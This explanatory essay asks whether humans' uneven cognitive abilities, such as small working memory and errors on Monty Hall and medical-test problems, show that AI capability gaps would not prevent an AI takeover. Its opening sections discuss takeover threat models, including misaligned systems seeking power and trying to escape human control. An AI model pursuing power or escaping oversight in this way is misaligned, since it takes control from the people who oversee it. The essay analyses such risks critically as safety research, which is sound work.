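# Uneven human cognitive abilities as evidence that dominance does not require uniform competence

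## The argument and what it has to show

Humans dominate the other animals on Earth, and the survival of gorillas, tigers and many other large animals now depends on what humans decide. Yet by several measures humans think badly. Many people give wrong answers to simple probability problems. Human working memory, the information a mind can hold and use at one moment, is small. People also have cognitive biases, which are errors in judgement that they repeatedly make in the same direction. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that an AI system with serious weaknesses of its own might likewise take power from humans, so people should not count on those weaknesses for protection.

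A person, a species or an AI system has an uneven, or jagged, ability profile when it is strong at some tasks and weak at others that look no harder. The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026) describes a man who told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. They advised him to walk, which would have left the car at home. A capability gap is a task like this one, at which an AI system does clearly worse than competent humans. Single gaps can close quickly, and the newest models may well pass the car question. But Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, questions the common expectation that the unevenness itself will fade.

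In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, a December 2025 survey of the year in large language models (the programs behind chatbots), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy remarked that human intelligence is also jagged, meaning strong in some areas and weak in others, but in a different way. He thinks it is a mistake to view language models as if they were animals, because their architecture, their training data and above all the pressures that shaped them differ from those behind a brain. People and language models can both be jagged and still have different weaknesses.

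In this argument, dominance means lasting power to decide what happens to others, whether or not anyone planned to gain it. Mountain gorillas almost died out in the 1980s, and conservation work has since brought them back to around 1,000, according to Information Matters. Their survival still depends on human choices, though no early human set out to rule over gorillas. Dominance differs from evolutionary success. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, accepts that humans are ecologically dominant but doubts that their intelligence has proved its worth, since horseshoe crabs have lasted about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens* without comparable intelligence. That doubt does not undermine the argument about AI, because a species that ruled for a short time and then destroyed itself would still have decided the fate of many others.

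In an AI takeover, AI systems would gain lasting control over humanity against its will, either suddenly or gradually. Humans would then be in the position that gorillas are in now relative to humans. Most writers who fear a takeover are worried about misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers and users did not intend.

### The inference in steps

Written out, the reasoning from human weakness to AI danger runs like this:

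1. Humans hold dominance over the other animals.
2. Humans have an uneven ability profile, with serious weaknesses in memory, calculation and judgement.
3. So dominance does not require being good at everything. (This is the weak claim.)
4. AI systems have an uneven ability profile as well, with capability gaps.
5. Those gaps would hinder a takeover no more than human weaknesses hindered human dominance.
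6. So the gaps AI systems actually have offer humans little protection against a takeover. (This is the strong claim.)

The weak claim, that dominance does not require competence at everything, follows from the two observations about humans. One counterexample is enough to refute a general rule, so the claim would hold even if humans were the only example in history.

The strong claim is about particular gaps, and it depends almost entirely on step 5. One example of uneven dominance cannot establish that step. A surgeon who is very bad at arithmetic can still operate well, but that doesn't show that a surgeon with a bad tremor can. Each gap has to be examined separately, and its effect may be a matter of degree, since a gap that does not prevent a takeover could still slow it down or make it easier to notice.

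The argument also has a selection problem. Humans became dominant, so none of their weaknesses prevented it. A list of those weaknesses therefore cannot show how many others would have prevented dominance. Every other species also has uneven abilities, and none has gained anything like human control over the rest. Some of their weaknesses presumably stopped them from doing so.

### The older argument from apes

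Arguments from human dominance predate the debate about jagged AI, and they usually leave out the unevenness of human abilities. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell called his version the gorilla problem. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans. Russell writes that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow" (quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*, 2024). He does not want humans to end up in the same position relative to superintelligent machines, whose abilities would far exceed those of people.

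*AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) develops a similar comparison into the "second species" argument. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI with at least roughly the range of human intellectual ability.) Human intelligence lets people coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, which gives them more control over the world than any other species has. If AI systems become better at the tasks that maintain this control, and are not motivated to obey people, humanity may drop to second place. The detailed version of the argument has four premises: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves; those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals; those goals will conflict with human ones; and the AIs will therefore gain control of humanity's future.

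Versions of this argument differ in how broad a superiority they assume. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, wrote of AIs significantly more intelligent than humans "in every cognitive domain". A system with serious capability gaps does not fit that description, so the comparison with apes does not apply to it without further argument. Ngo's narrower version concerns superiority at "the types of tasks by which we maintain and exert that control", which a system might have while failing at much else.

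The comparison has a weakness even where the AI is superior in every ability. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) pointed out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. He added that human control over other species has limits, and that intelligence may not be the best explanation of the control humans do have, since a single human without education or help would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. He gave most weight to the point that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of the process of building AI systems and giving them power.

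Carlsmith thinks the second species argument still gives a reason for caution. Intelligent agents can be an extremely powerful force for changing their surroundings in pursuit of their objectives, and human abilities are the most powerful example so far. Anyone who releases much more of that force into the world should expect dramatic effects and wonder how well people could control them. In a January 2024 essay, Carlsmith still liked the argument as an intuition pump but called it very far from airtight.

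The comparison between chimpanzees and mice is also relevant to uneven AI. Chimpanzees are far more intelligent than mice in general but gained no dominance from it, while humans became dominant without being competent at everything. In both cases, overall intelligence is a poor guide to dominance. It matters more which abilities bring power and which ones an agent can do without.

### Superiority in a few domains

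The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reached a version of this conclusion from the limits of the human mind. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) describes an imaginary company that offers the public an AI system that cannot multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number. The company explains that the system is a human-level AI and that most people cannot do these things either. Yampolskiy counts an agent as fully general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn, and humans do not meet that standard. For example, specialised AI could already estimate a speaker's face from a recording of their voice in 2020, but no human can learn to do this. Yampolskiy also takes examples of human limits from the AI researcher François Chollet, including multiplying ten-digit numbers and handling spaces of four or more dimensions.

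Researchers still dispute whether human intelligence is general. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner whom Yampolskiy draws on, called human generality an illusion. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reported. The weak claim does not depend on who is right, because someone who thinks the human mind is general can still admit that it is bad at long multiplication.

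Yampolskiy writes in the conclusions that AI does not have to be general to be dangerous, because it only needs to be superior to humans in "a few strategic domains". This goes well beyond the weak claim. The fact that humans lack many abilities shows that an agent can do without them, but not that a few abilities are enough. Yampolskiy does not specify the strategic domains or argue that weaknesses elsewhere would leave performance in them intact.

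Carlsmith's report is more definite, defining an AI system as having "advanced capabilities" if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world when performed at an advanced level. Its examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. Many smaller systems working together can qualify. Because the definition requires only some set of such tasks, a system could meet it and still have capability gaps. Carlsmith says explicitly that the condition does not require AGI, superintelligence or "human-level AI".

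Gaps in ability still matter. Carlsmith deliberately set the bar low to include weaker systems, and warned that some of these might not be very threatening even in aggregate. He had yet to hear of a good capability threshold that was both necessary and sufficient for danger. The system also has to automate the chosen tasks almost completely, so a weakness at an essential step of scientific research would keep it below the bar in research. And advanced capability is only one of the three properties that make a system worrying in his account. The others are agentic planning, which means making and carrying out plans based on a model of the world, and strategic awareness, which means that this model represents reasonably well the effects of gaining power over people. A large enough gap in either would take a system out of the class that Carlsmith worries about.

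The strong claim, even if true, does not by itself make a takeover likely. Carlsmith's full argument also requires that people have strong incentives to build such systems, and that systems that do not seek power are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy. Some of the deployed systems must then seek power in harmful ways, and their power-seeking must grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. Carlsmith put the chance of such an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent in April 2021, and at more than 10 per cent in May 2022.

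Influence can also come from sources other than ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system with fairly limited cognitive capabilities may have large consequences because people deploy it widely or give it a critical role. Much of its power then comes from the people who give it that role, so knowing what the system can and cannot do is not enough to judge how dangerous it is.

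### Five questions for any case

Step 5 of the inference, that AI systems' gaps are like human weaknesses, can fail in several ways. Five questions help check whether it fails in a given case.

1. Was the weakness a shortfall from an ideal or from a rival? Yampolskiy measures people against a learner that can learn anything, and no such learner competed with early humans. No gorilla was better at multiplication. A capability gap, by contrast, is by definition a shortfall from competent humans, and in a takeover humans are the rival.

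2. Did the route to power depend on it? People did not need to picture four dimensions in order to farm or to raise armies. Where a task cannot do without the weak ability, that ability is a bottleneck: it limits the result however strong the others are.

3. What made up for it, and who supplied that? Someone who cannot multiply large numbers in their head can use paper, a calculator or a colleague. These are outside aids, and for humans the suppliers have mostly been other humans. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* traces human power largely to shared and accumulated knowledge. AI systems may be even better at drawing on that stock, but their power would also depend on the access, roles and rights that people choose to grant them. A rival who supplies the aid may be able to take it away.

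4. How many failures could the agent survive? Early humans lived in many groups, and a fatal mistake by one of them left the others alive. A single AI system that tries to escape human control might get one attempt before its operators shut it down. If thousands of copies are running in different places, the number could be much larger.

5. Could the rival see the weakness and use it? Gorillas could not study human errors of judgement and plan around them. Humans can do this to AI systems, and have. Programs that beat the best human players at the board game Go turned out to have a glaring weakness, and players of intermediate strength could win once they knew about it. *When human level is the wrong threshold for AI* takes from this that an AI system can match a human achievement without all the skills that humans need for it. That supports the weak claim, but the games the programs lost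 are evidence against the strong one.

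## Chimpanzee and human working memory

If early humans came to dominate their closest relatives despite being worse than them at some basic mental ability, the argument from human weakness would have an example of a winner that was behind a rival, not merely imperfect. The usual candidate is working memory, at which chimpanzees are said to outperform humans. The AI researcher Pierre-Yves Oudeyer made a version of this argument in an interview published as Eppe and Oudeyer (2021), *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche*, saying that many primates have much better working memory than humans, yet humans are the ones with language and culture. The popular belief comes mostly from a two-page report on a single chimpanzee, Ayumu.

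### The numeral test

*Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) describes experiments with six chimpanzees, three mothers and their offspring, at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute. In 2004, when the young chimpanzees turned four, the researchers began teaching the pairs to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in ascending order, wherever they appeared on a touch screen. About a year later, the researchers turned this task into a memory test. As soon as a chimpanzee touched the lowest numeral, white squares covered the others, and it had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid.

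The researchers then built a timed version to compare chimpanzees with people. The subject touched a white circle and five numerals appeared, for example 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9. After 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds, white squares replaced the numerals, and the subject had to touch the squares in ascending order of the numerals they hid. Someone guessing would get the whole sequence right about once in 120 attempts. At 210 milliseconds, the subject has no time to scan the screen and must take in all five numerals at a glance.

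Ayumu, his mother Ai and nine university students took this test. Ai and the students did worse as the exposure got shorter, and Ai scored below the students' average. At 210 milliseconds, she and the students got between 20 and 40 per cent of trials right. Ayumu got about 79 per cent, and his score hardly changed with exposure time. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults. They likened it to eidetic imagery, the ability of some children to keep a detailed image of a scene after it has gone.

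That conclusion was broad given the data. Only one young chimpanzee took the timed test alongside people, and he was the best performer of the six. The only adult chimpanzee in the comparison did worse than the average student.

The public drew an even broader conclusion. New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) collected reactions, including one from a person who declared themselves officially "dumber than a chimp". But Matsuzawa himself said that chimpanzees were better than humans at one type of memory test, and he stressed that it was only one.

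### What practice changed

Ayumu had more practice than the human students. He had spent a long time on the untimed version of the task before he began the timed one, which he did for ten sessions of 50 trials. Each student had one session and no practice. Inoue and Matsuzawa pointed out that Ayumu's score held up at short exposures from his first timed session, but by then he already knew the task well.

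Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, gave two people practice at the same task, and their accuracy rose to Ayumu's level. A year later, Cook and Wilson trained two university students, who outperformed him. Terhune, Rothen and Cohen Kadosh (2013), in *Correcting misconceptions about synaesthesia*, report that the students scored 93 and 97 per cent on the hardest version, against Ayumu's 79. They were responding to Nicholas Humphrey's proposal that Ayumu might have synaesthesia, with each numeral calling up a colour that helped him remember. They argued that his performance did not need an extraordinary explanation, because trained humans could beat it.

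These samples are tiny: one outstanding chimpanzee, nine unpractised students, and four practised people across the two follow-up studies. Two people are enough to show that humans can reach Ayumu's score, but samples this small cannot show how well an average person would do with practice, or whether other young chimpanzees could match Ayumu.

Roberts and Quillinan's *The Chimp Challenge* ran a larger but messier test by turning the task into an online game, which about 170 people played over a month. As a group, the players did slightly better than the original students and clearly worse than Ayumu. But 66 of them came within 5 per cent of his score on five numerals at 210 milliseconds or less, and players improved with practice. The game was easier than the original in one respect, because its numerals always ran in sequence from 1 and a player could work out some of them by elimination.

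Roberts and Quillinan nevertheless concluded, with some justification, that Ayumu was still ahead. Matsuzawa reported in 2009 that a chimpanzee could get about 80 per cent right with eight numerals shown for 210 milliseconds. The best online player got 80 per cent with six numerals and 60 per cent with seven, on only five trials each. With nine, the best player got 18 per cent. The two correction studies used five numerals, so they don't address the eight-numeral result. However, half the online players completed 24 trials or fewer, whereas Ayumu had years of training. No published study in this line of work has given people comparable practice on eight numerals, so a chimpanzee advantage there remains possible.

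Matsuzawa also proposed that humans are good at linking symbols to meanings, and that these links put an extra load on memory when numerals flash past. This theory would suit the argument about AI very well, because one of humans' great strengths would then cause a weakness that chimpanzees lack. Roberts and Quillinan tested part of the theory by replacing the numerals with colours, arrows and arbitrary shapes, which should carry fewer links. Players got about 10 per cent fewer of these symbols right per trial. The unfamiliarity of the shapes may explain some of the drop, but the result does not support the theory.

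Muramatsu and Matsuzawa (2023), of the Kyoto group, still describe the memory of young chimpanzees as extraordinary in *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, but accept that several years of daily touch-screen use may have made the animals quicker. In their experiment, which required no memory from the humans, chimpanzees took about 700 milliseconds to make their first touch and people took about 1,000. As the task got harder, the chimpanzees stayed fast but became less accurate, while the people slowed down. A habit of answering quickly may explain part of the chimpanzees' apparent memory advantage in such tests.

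Ayumu's test may not measure working memory. In *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, Read, Manrique and Walker (2022) argue that working memory involves holding information and doing something with it, so a brief camera-like image does not qualify. The experiment varied how long the numerals stayed on the screen but imposed no delay before the answer. The white squares also may not have erased the after-image on the retina.

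### How many items a mind can hold

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the limit of human working memory at seven items, plus or minus two. Nelson Cowan later argued for about four. Miller's larger number depends on memory strategies, as Read and colleagues explain, while Cowan's is the number of items a person can keep in the focus of attention at once. For example, a person trying to remember a string of digits can repeat them silently, or group 1, 9, 4 and 5 into a single familiar year. Most researchers now accept a figure of around four, according to Balakhonov and Rose (2017) in *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity*.

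Balakhonov and Rose also found a working memory capacity of about four items in two carrion crows. Each crow saw two to five coloured squares, which vanished briefly and came back with one colour changed, and had to peck the changed square. After about ten months of training, the birds were right about 95 per cent of the time with two squares, but only about 57 per cent with five. Earlier tests of macaques on a nearly identical task had given a similar estimate. If these estimates were directly comparable with the human one, people would hold no more items in working memory than crows do.

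Estimates of human and animal working memory capacity are not directly comparable. Some experiments put the capacity of rhesus macaques at two items, and estimates for pigeons range from one to two. Estimates for the same species can thus differ by a factor of two when researchers change the task or the analysis. Some theorists doubt that memory has a fixed number of slots. They think each added item makes the memory of all the others less precise, in which case measured capacity partly reflects how much precision the task demands. Estimates also depend on whether the subject can group or rehearse the items and how long it has to wait before responding.

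Read and colleagues estimate that chimpanzees can hold two items in working memory, plus or minus one, compared with Miller's seven for humans. They base this on a reanalysis of many experiments, including the numeral tests. In one of Ai's earlier sessions, she ordered five numerals correctly 65 per cent of the time. She touched the first numeral while it was still visible, and only one square was left for the last, so she had to remember three positions at most. Read and colleagues calculate that she could have scored about the same by remembering two of them and often guessing.

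Some of their other evidence is weaker. In one experiment, orangutans and gorillas saw how far away a grape was, then saw two sticks, one after the other. When they chose a stick to reach the grape, they tended to take the longer one even when the shorter would do. Read and colleagues infer that the apes remembered both sticks but had forgotten the distance, which would mean they held two items in working memory, but an ape with an imprecise memory of all three would have behaved the same way.

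A 2019 study was much more favorable to chimpanzees. They searched a row of boxes for food and had to avoid the ones they had already emptied. According to The Conversation's *Chimpanzees’ working memory is remarkably similar to our own*, the best of them remembered at least four items, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven. Read and colleagues object that the researchers compared their best chimpanzees with the average child. When different-looking boxes changed places after every choice, only one chimpanzee reached the six-box level that all the children faced. In Read and colleagues' reanalysis, chimpanzees in general perform like children of about three and a half.

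The figure of two is therefore open to dispute, and some chimpanzees probably do better. But the dispute is over whether chimpanzees roughly equal adult humans or fall short of them, and by how much. Brain research also supports the view that humans have the greater capacity. Levy (2023), in *The prefrontal cortex*, reviewed work on the front part of the brain in monkeys and people and found that they share the basic operations of working memory. He links the much larger frontmost area in humans to a greater capacity.

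### Memory for order

Ayumu saw all his numerals at once, but much of what people remember arrives in sequence, as speech does. The difference between humans and other apes looks much larger when they have to remember sequences. Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023) tested this on bonobos, which are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, in *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*.

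In a test of memory for a single item, two bonobos saw a blue or a yellow square for two seconds and later had to pick the same colour from a pair. With no delay, one chose correctly 85 per cent of the time and the other 88 per cent. Accuracy fell to just over 70 per cent after a two-second delay and was close to chance after ten seconds. People can do this kind of task without error after 48 hours.

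The next test was whether bonobos could remember the order of two colours, which a screen showed in succession for one second each. For example, a bonobo had to press the left button if yellow came first and blue second, and the right button after any other combination, including blue and then yellow. Four bonobos completed an average of about 2,370 trials each, but in the final 120 they still scored around 50 per cent, which is what guessing would give. One of them, Kanzi, scored a little over 60 per cent across the whole experiment. Five students who took a similar test reached about 79 per cent after some 22 trials.

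This comparison is also small, and it is not perfectly fair because the students read a short instruction telling them to collect happy faces and had a lifetime of experience with puzzles on screens. But the imbalance in practice is the reverse of the one in Ayumu's case, as the apes had about a hundred times as many trials as the humans and still did not learn. The finding also fits an earlier analysis of more than 100 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals, in which the animals confused short sequences in similar ways. A further test, meant to show how bonobos store two successive pictures, was uninformative. Lind and colleagues suggest that humans are unusual in being able to retain arbitrary information and its order, though they do not deny that apes have other kinds of long-term memory.

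Human working memory is very small, which is one reason people write things down. Even so, humans seem to match or outperform other apes on most of the tasks researchers have tried. The famous exception was chimpanzees' memory for briefly shown numerals, but their advantage at five numerals disappeared when humans practiced. One highly trained chimpanzee may still be better than humans at taking in eight numerals at a glance.

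The weak claim, that dominance does not require being good at everything, does not depend on the evidence from Ayumu. Yampolskiy notes that humans lack some abilities that other animals have, and Oudeyer gives the example of species that find their way by smell far better than people can. The strong claim requires that humans became dominant despite having worse memory than their rivals, which the chimpanzee experiments do not show.

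The work on sequences may even count against the argument. Lind and colleagues describe memory for order as a possible bottleneck, because an animal that loses the order of events as it perceives them cannot recover that order by later reasoning. They think this could be one reason why only humans developed language and culture on a large scale. If they are right, humans became dominant partly because they were better than other apes at a kind of memory that speech and teaching depend on.

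## Human errors in probability

Much of the evidence that people reason badly comes from short puzzles about probability. Psychologists have favoured two of them, the medical test problem and the Monty Hall problem, for decades. In experiments on the Monty Hall problem, pigeons seemed to do better than students. If they did, probability would be another case, like Ayumu's memory for numerals, in which humans lose to an animal they dominate.

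### The medical test problem

Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 1,000. A test for it detects every case, but also comes out positive for 5 per cent of healthy people. If a doctor knows only that a patient tested positive, how likely is the patient to have the disease?

Imagine that 1,000 people take the test. One of them has the disease and tests positive. Of the 999 healthy people, 5 per cent, or about 50, test positive too. That makes about 51 positive results, only one of which belongs to a sick person, so the chance is about 2 per cent. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

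P(disease | positive) = (0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0196

The figure of 0.001 is the base rate, the proportion of people taking the test who have the disease. Anyone who ignores it and considers only the test's accuracy will get a much higher answer. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect.

In 1978 Casscells and colleagues asked 60 students and doctors at Harvard Medical School the question. Eleven answered correctly and 27 said 95 per cent, according to NEJM CardioExchange's *"Numbers Traps" in Clinical Practice* (2011). Manrai and colleagues asked 61 doctors, hospital staff and medical students the same question in 2014, and 14 answered correctly, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*.

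People who answer 95 per cent have probably subtracted 5 from 100. But the 5 per cent is a share of healthy people, and the question is about people who test positive. The mistake may come more from confusion about which group a percentage refers to than from a settled habit of ignoring base rates. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) points out that the typical mistake changes with the wording, and that people often give the base rate itself as their answer. The 1978 question left out how often the test detects the disease, so the doctors had to assume that it missed nobody. If the test did miss some cases, the right answer would be below 2 per cent, so the omission does not excuse an answer of 95 per cent.

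### The Monty Hall problem

The second puzzle is the Monty Hall problem, named after the host of an American game show. A contestant picks one of three doors. One hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens one of the doors the contestant did not pick to reveal a goat. The contestant can then stay with the first door or switch to the other closed one.

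Switching wins two times in three. The first pick is right one time in three, and then switching loses. The other two times, the contestant has picked a goat. The host can't open that door or the one with the car, so he opens the door with the second goat, and the car is behind the remaining door.

In the Monty Hall dilemma, most people stay with the door they first chose, and most think that the two remaining doors are equally likely to win. *Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma* (Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues, 2018) cites a comparison of several cultures in which between 79 and 87 per cent of people stayed.

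Herbranson and Schroeder (2010), in *Are Birds Smarter Than Mathematicians?*, gave the Monty Hall problem to six pigeons. On each trial, a computer randomly chose one of three lit keys as the winner. After the pigeon pecked a key, all three went dark for a second, then the pecked key and one other lit up again. The winner was always one of these two. If the pigeon's second peck landed on the winner, it got about three seconds of access to grain. On the first day, the pigeons switched keys on 36 per cent of trials. By day 30, they switched on 96 per cent and won food on 64 per cent, close to the best possible rate of 67 per cent.

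Six students then played the same game on a touch screen, for points and without any story about doors. They switched on 57 per cent of the first 50 trials and 66 per cent of the last 50, out of 200. They seem to have drifted towards probability matching, which means choosing an option about as often as it pays off. Switching at random on two thirds of trials wins only 56 per cent of the time, whereas always switching wins 67 per cent. When Herbranson and Schroeder changed the odds so that staying won two times in three, a new group of pigeons was switching on only 4 per cent of trials by day 15. Another six students given these odds were still switching on 28 per cent at the end.

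Here too, the pigeons had much more practice than the students. They took about 25 days to settle into a steady pattern, at up to 100 trials a day, and would have passed the students' total of 200 trials within about a week. Herbranson and Schroeder reply that the students did most of their learning in the first 50 trials and hardly changed after that, but they do not rule out that people would improve with much longer training.

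Pigeons did less well in later experiments. Stagner, Rayburn-Reeves and Zentall (2013), in *The Monty Hall dilemma in pigeons*, trained six birds on a very similar task. They switched on 62 per cent of trials in session 30 and on 79 per cent in session 70, after more than 6,000 trials each. Two of the six were still switching only about half the time. Mazur and Kahlbaugh (2012), in *Choice behavior of pigeons (Columba livia), college students, and preschool children*, found that students began to switch on most trials much sooner than pigeons did. Only a few individuals of each species came close to switching every time. When the researchers raised the chance of winning after a switch to 90 per cent, all the students and all but one of the pigeons learned to switch nearly always. Mazur and Kahlbaugh concluded that a main obstacle for both species is learning from experience to tell a one-third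 chance from a two-thirds chance. So pigeons can learn the best strategy, but it's far from clear that they learn it better than people.

The human failure itself is well established. Saenen and colleagues reviewed 26 articles and found causes at every stage of the game:

- Before the host acts, some people misjudge the starting odds, or feel that their own pick has made a door more likely to win.
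- Once a door is open, many forget that the host knew where the car was. They count two closed doors and give each a chance of one half.
- People also expect to feel worse if they switch and lose than if they stay and lose. In one experiment, a computer made the first pick, and people switched more often.
- After losing by switching, players tend to think about how they would have won by staying. Over many rounds they overestimate how often switching has made them lose.

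Players did not end up switching every time in any of the reviewed studies that gave them feedback. They switched more often when there were more doors or when they had to imagine being the host.

Staying is sometimes the right choice. Saenen and colleagues also describe a variant called Mean Monty, in which the host opens a door only if the contestant has already picked the car, so anyone who switches loses. A person who doesn't know the host's rule has some reason to distrust the offer to switch, but this doesn't justify staying for players who have seen the results of dozens of rounds.

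### A shortcut most people ignored

In another experiment, monkeys beat humans more clearly, though the task had nothing to do with probability. *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys but not humans show cognitive flexibility* (Watzek, Pope and Brosnan, 2019) tested whether people would drop a working rule when a quicker one appeared. The researchers trained 60 students, 22 capuchin monkeys and 7 rhesus macaques to move a cursor to a striped square, then to a dotted square, and then to a blue triangle that appeared after those two steps. Those who passed the training did 192 test trials. In half of them, the triangle was visible from the start, and going straight to it earned the same reward.

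All 27 monkeys that reached the test used the shortcut on more than 5 per cent of the trials that offered it, compared with 22 of the 56 students. Nineteen monkeys and one student took it the first time they could. The gap was even larger in an earlier version of the task, in which baboons took the shortcut 99 per cent of the time and more than nine in ten people hardly ever did.

The students may have been less motivated than the monkeys, because the monkeys could earn food while the students got course credit however well they did. But poor motivation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In other studies with the earlier version, half the students kept to the long route after the researchers told them not to be afraid to try something new, and about 30 per cent did so even after watching a video of the shortcut. Seminomadic Himba people in Namibia used the shortcut more than Western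 students did, but 60 to 70 per cent of the Himba never adopted it.

Watzek and colleagues suspected that monkeys take the shortcut because their working memory is small and the long route requires more remembering. They therefore kept both squares on the screen throughout, but the monkeys still took the shortcut. The researchers now think that people put the rule into words and so remember it more firmly. The students learned the sequence in a median of 56 trials, compared with about 1,000 for the macaques and 2,300 for the capuchins. The students also had less to gain from an easier method, because they were right on 97 per cent of all test trials, compared with 92 per cent for macaques and 86 per cent for capuchins. If this explanation is correct, the students overlooked the shortcut because they were so good at learning the rule.

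### Are these errors real defects?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued since the 1990s that the medical test problem makes people look worse at probability than they are. Percentages are a recent invention, while people have always met events one at a time and been able to count them. He and Ulrich Hoffrage gave people a range of such problems. People answered correctly 16 per cent of the time when the problems used probabilities, and nearly 50 per cent of the time when they used counts.

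In *Are humans good intuitive statisticians after all?*, Cosmides and Tooby (1996) did the same with the Harvard question. Three of 25 Stanford students solved the original. Other students read that 1 in every 1,000 Americans has the disease, that the test always detects it, and that 50 out of every 1,000 healthy people also test positive. They had to say how many of the people who test positive are ill. Nineteen of 25 solved this version, as did 72 per cent in a second study.

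Counts make the arithmetic easier than percentages do. In Gigerenzer's version, a person reads how many sick people and how many healthy people test positive, and only has to compare the two numbers, which already include the base rate. Cosmides and Tooby proposed that evolution gave the mind a specialised mechanism for handling frequencies. Many psychologists reject that explanation and argue that counts help because they make it obvious which group is part of which. Johnson and Tubau report that counts without this clear structure help little more than percentages do.

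The size of the benefit is also uncertain. In the experiments that McDowell and Jacobs pooled in 2017, people solved 24 per cent of problems stated as counts and 4 per cent of those stated as probabilities. Counts helped a lot, but about three quarters of the answers were still wrong. The Monty Hall experiments also pose a problem for Gigerenzer's view, because players see wins and losses one at a time, much as people do in ordinary life, and most still fail to settle on the best strategy.

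The cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths defends human thinking on different grounds in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020). He starts from the constraints on a person: a lifetime of less than a million hours, one brain of fixed capacity, and no way to copy its contents into another brain. Under these limits, a good method gives decent answers for little effort. He uses the Rubik's cube as an example. A computer can solve any position in at most 20 moves, but it needs a gigantic table of stored solutions. The fastest human solvers use methods that take about 50 moves but fit in a short booklet, which makes them much better suited to a brain.

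This defence is plausible for many habits of thought, including the students' habit of keeping a rule that had already worked. It is less convincing for the medical test, because working through 1,000 imaginary patients takes about a minute and doctors have good reason to do it. A defender would have to show what doctors gain by answering 95 per cent, since otherwise almost any mistake could be excused as a sensible saving of effort.

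*Biases are engines of cognition* (2022), a short essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, applies a similar idea to intelligence as a whole. It makes a form of the weak claim, arguing that each bias exploits some regularity in the world and that enough biases together produced general intelligence without anything close to perfect reasoning. However, the essay doesn't test whether particular biases were useful, and a mind could become powerful despite some errors that never helped it.

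Critics of the kinder view of human reasoning can point to errors where the stakes are high. WGBH's *Doctors muddled statistical knowledge may harm patients* (2015) describes how the New England Center for Investigative Reporting investigated prenatal screening and found that some women had aborted healthy fetuses after false positive results, swayed by impressive statistics and poor advice from their doctors. The doctors' statistical errors weren't the only cause, because the four main companies selling the tests had overstated their accuracy.

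Surveys suggest that the problem is common. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* surveyed 414 doctors in Istanbul. For a patient whose chance of breast cancer was about 0.2 per cent before any test, their median estimate was 10 per cent. For cervical cancer, it was 5 per cent, when the true figure was 0.01 per cent. These doctors misjudged the base rate itself rather than neglecting it, so simply putting the question in counts would not correct the error. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* found that American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants also overestimated the chance of disease, both before and after testing. Both surveys used written cases, so they do not show how often such mistakes change a patient's treatment.

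*Ending the Rationality Wars* argues that nearly all of the apparent disagreement between the two sides of the debate over human rationality is rhetorical. People make serious errors on many problems, and they make fewer when the same problems are presented in a form that suits them. The second finding matters as much as the first for the argument about AI, because it means that an outside aid as simple as a reworded question can partly make up for the weakness.

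### Biases in other animals

Other animals also make systematic errors in judging odds, so human errors do not show that humans became dominant despite a disadvantage in this ability. In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) let starlings choose between two options. One gave food half the time, but the bird learned the outcome only after ten seconds. The other gave food only a fifth of the time, but a signal showed at once whether food would come at the end of the wait. The starlings preferred the second option, even though they got less food and could not use the early information to change the outcome.

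The starlings chose the worse option 99.9 per cent of the time. They kept choosing it even when the researchers cut its chance of food to 10 per cent, and so lost four fifths of the food they could have had. When they could choose between the signals directly, they preferred the ones more likely to be followed by food, so they had not misunderstood them. Pigeons in earlier experiments had also preferred a 20 per cent chance of food with early information to a 50 per cent chance without it.

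Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the birds' behaviour much as Gigerenzer explains the doctors'. Early information is valuable in the wild because a bird that learns its prey will escape can give up the chase and look for food elsewhere. In the laboratory, the bird had to wait anyway, so a preference that normally helps it led to heavy losses.

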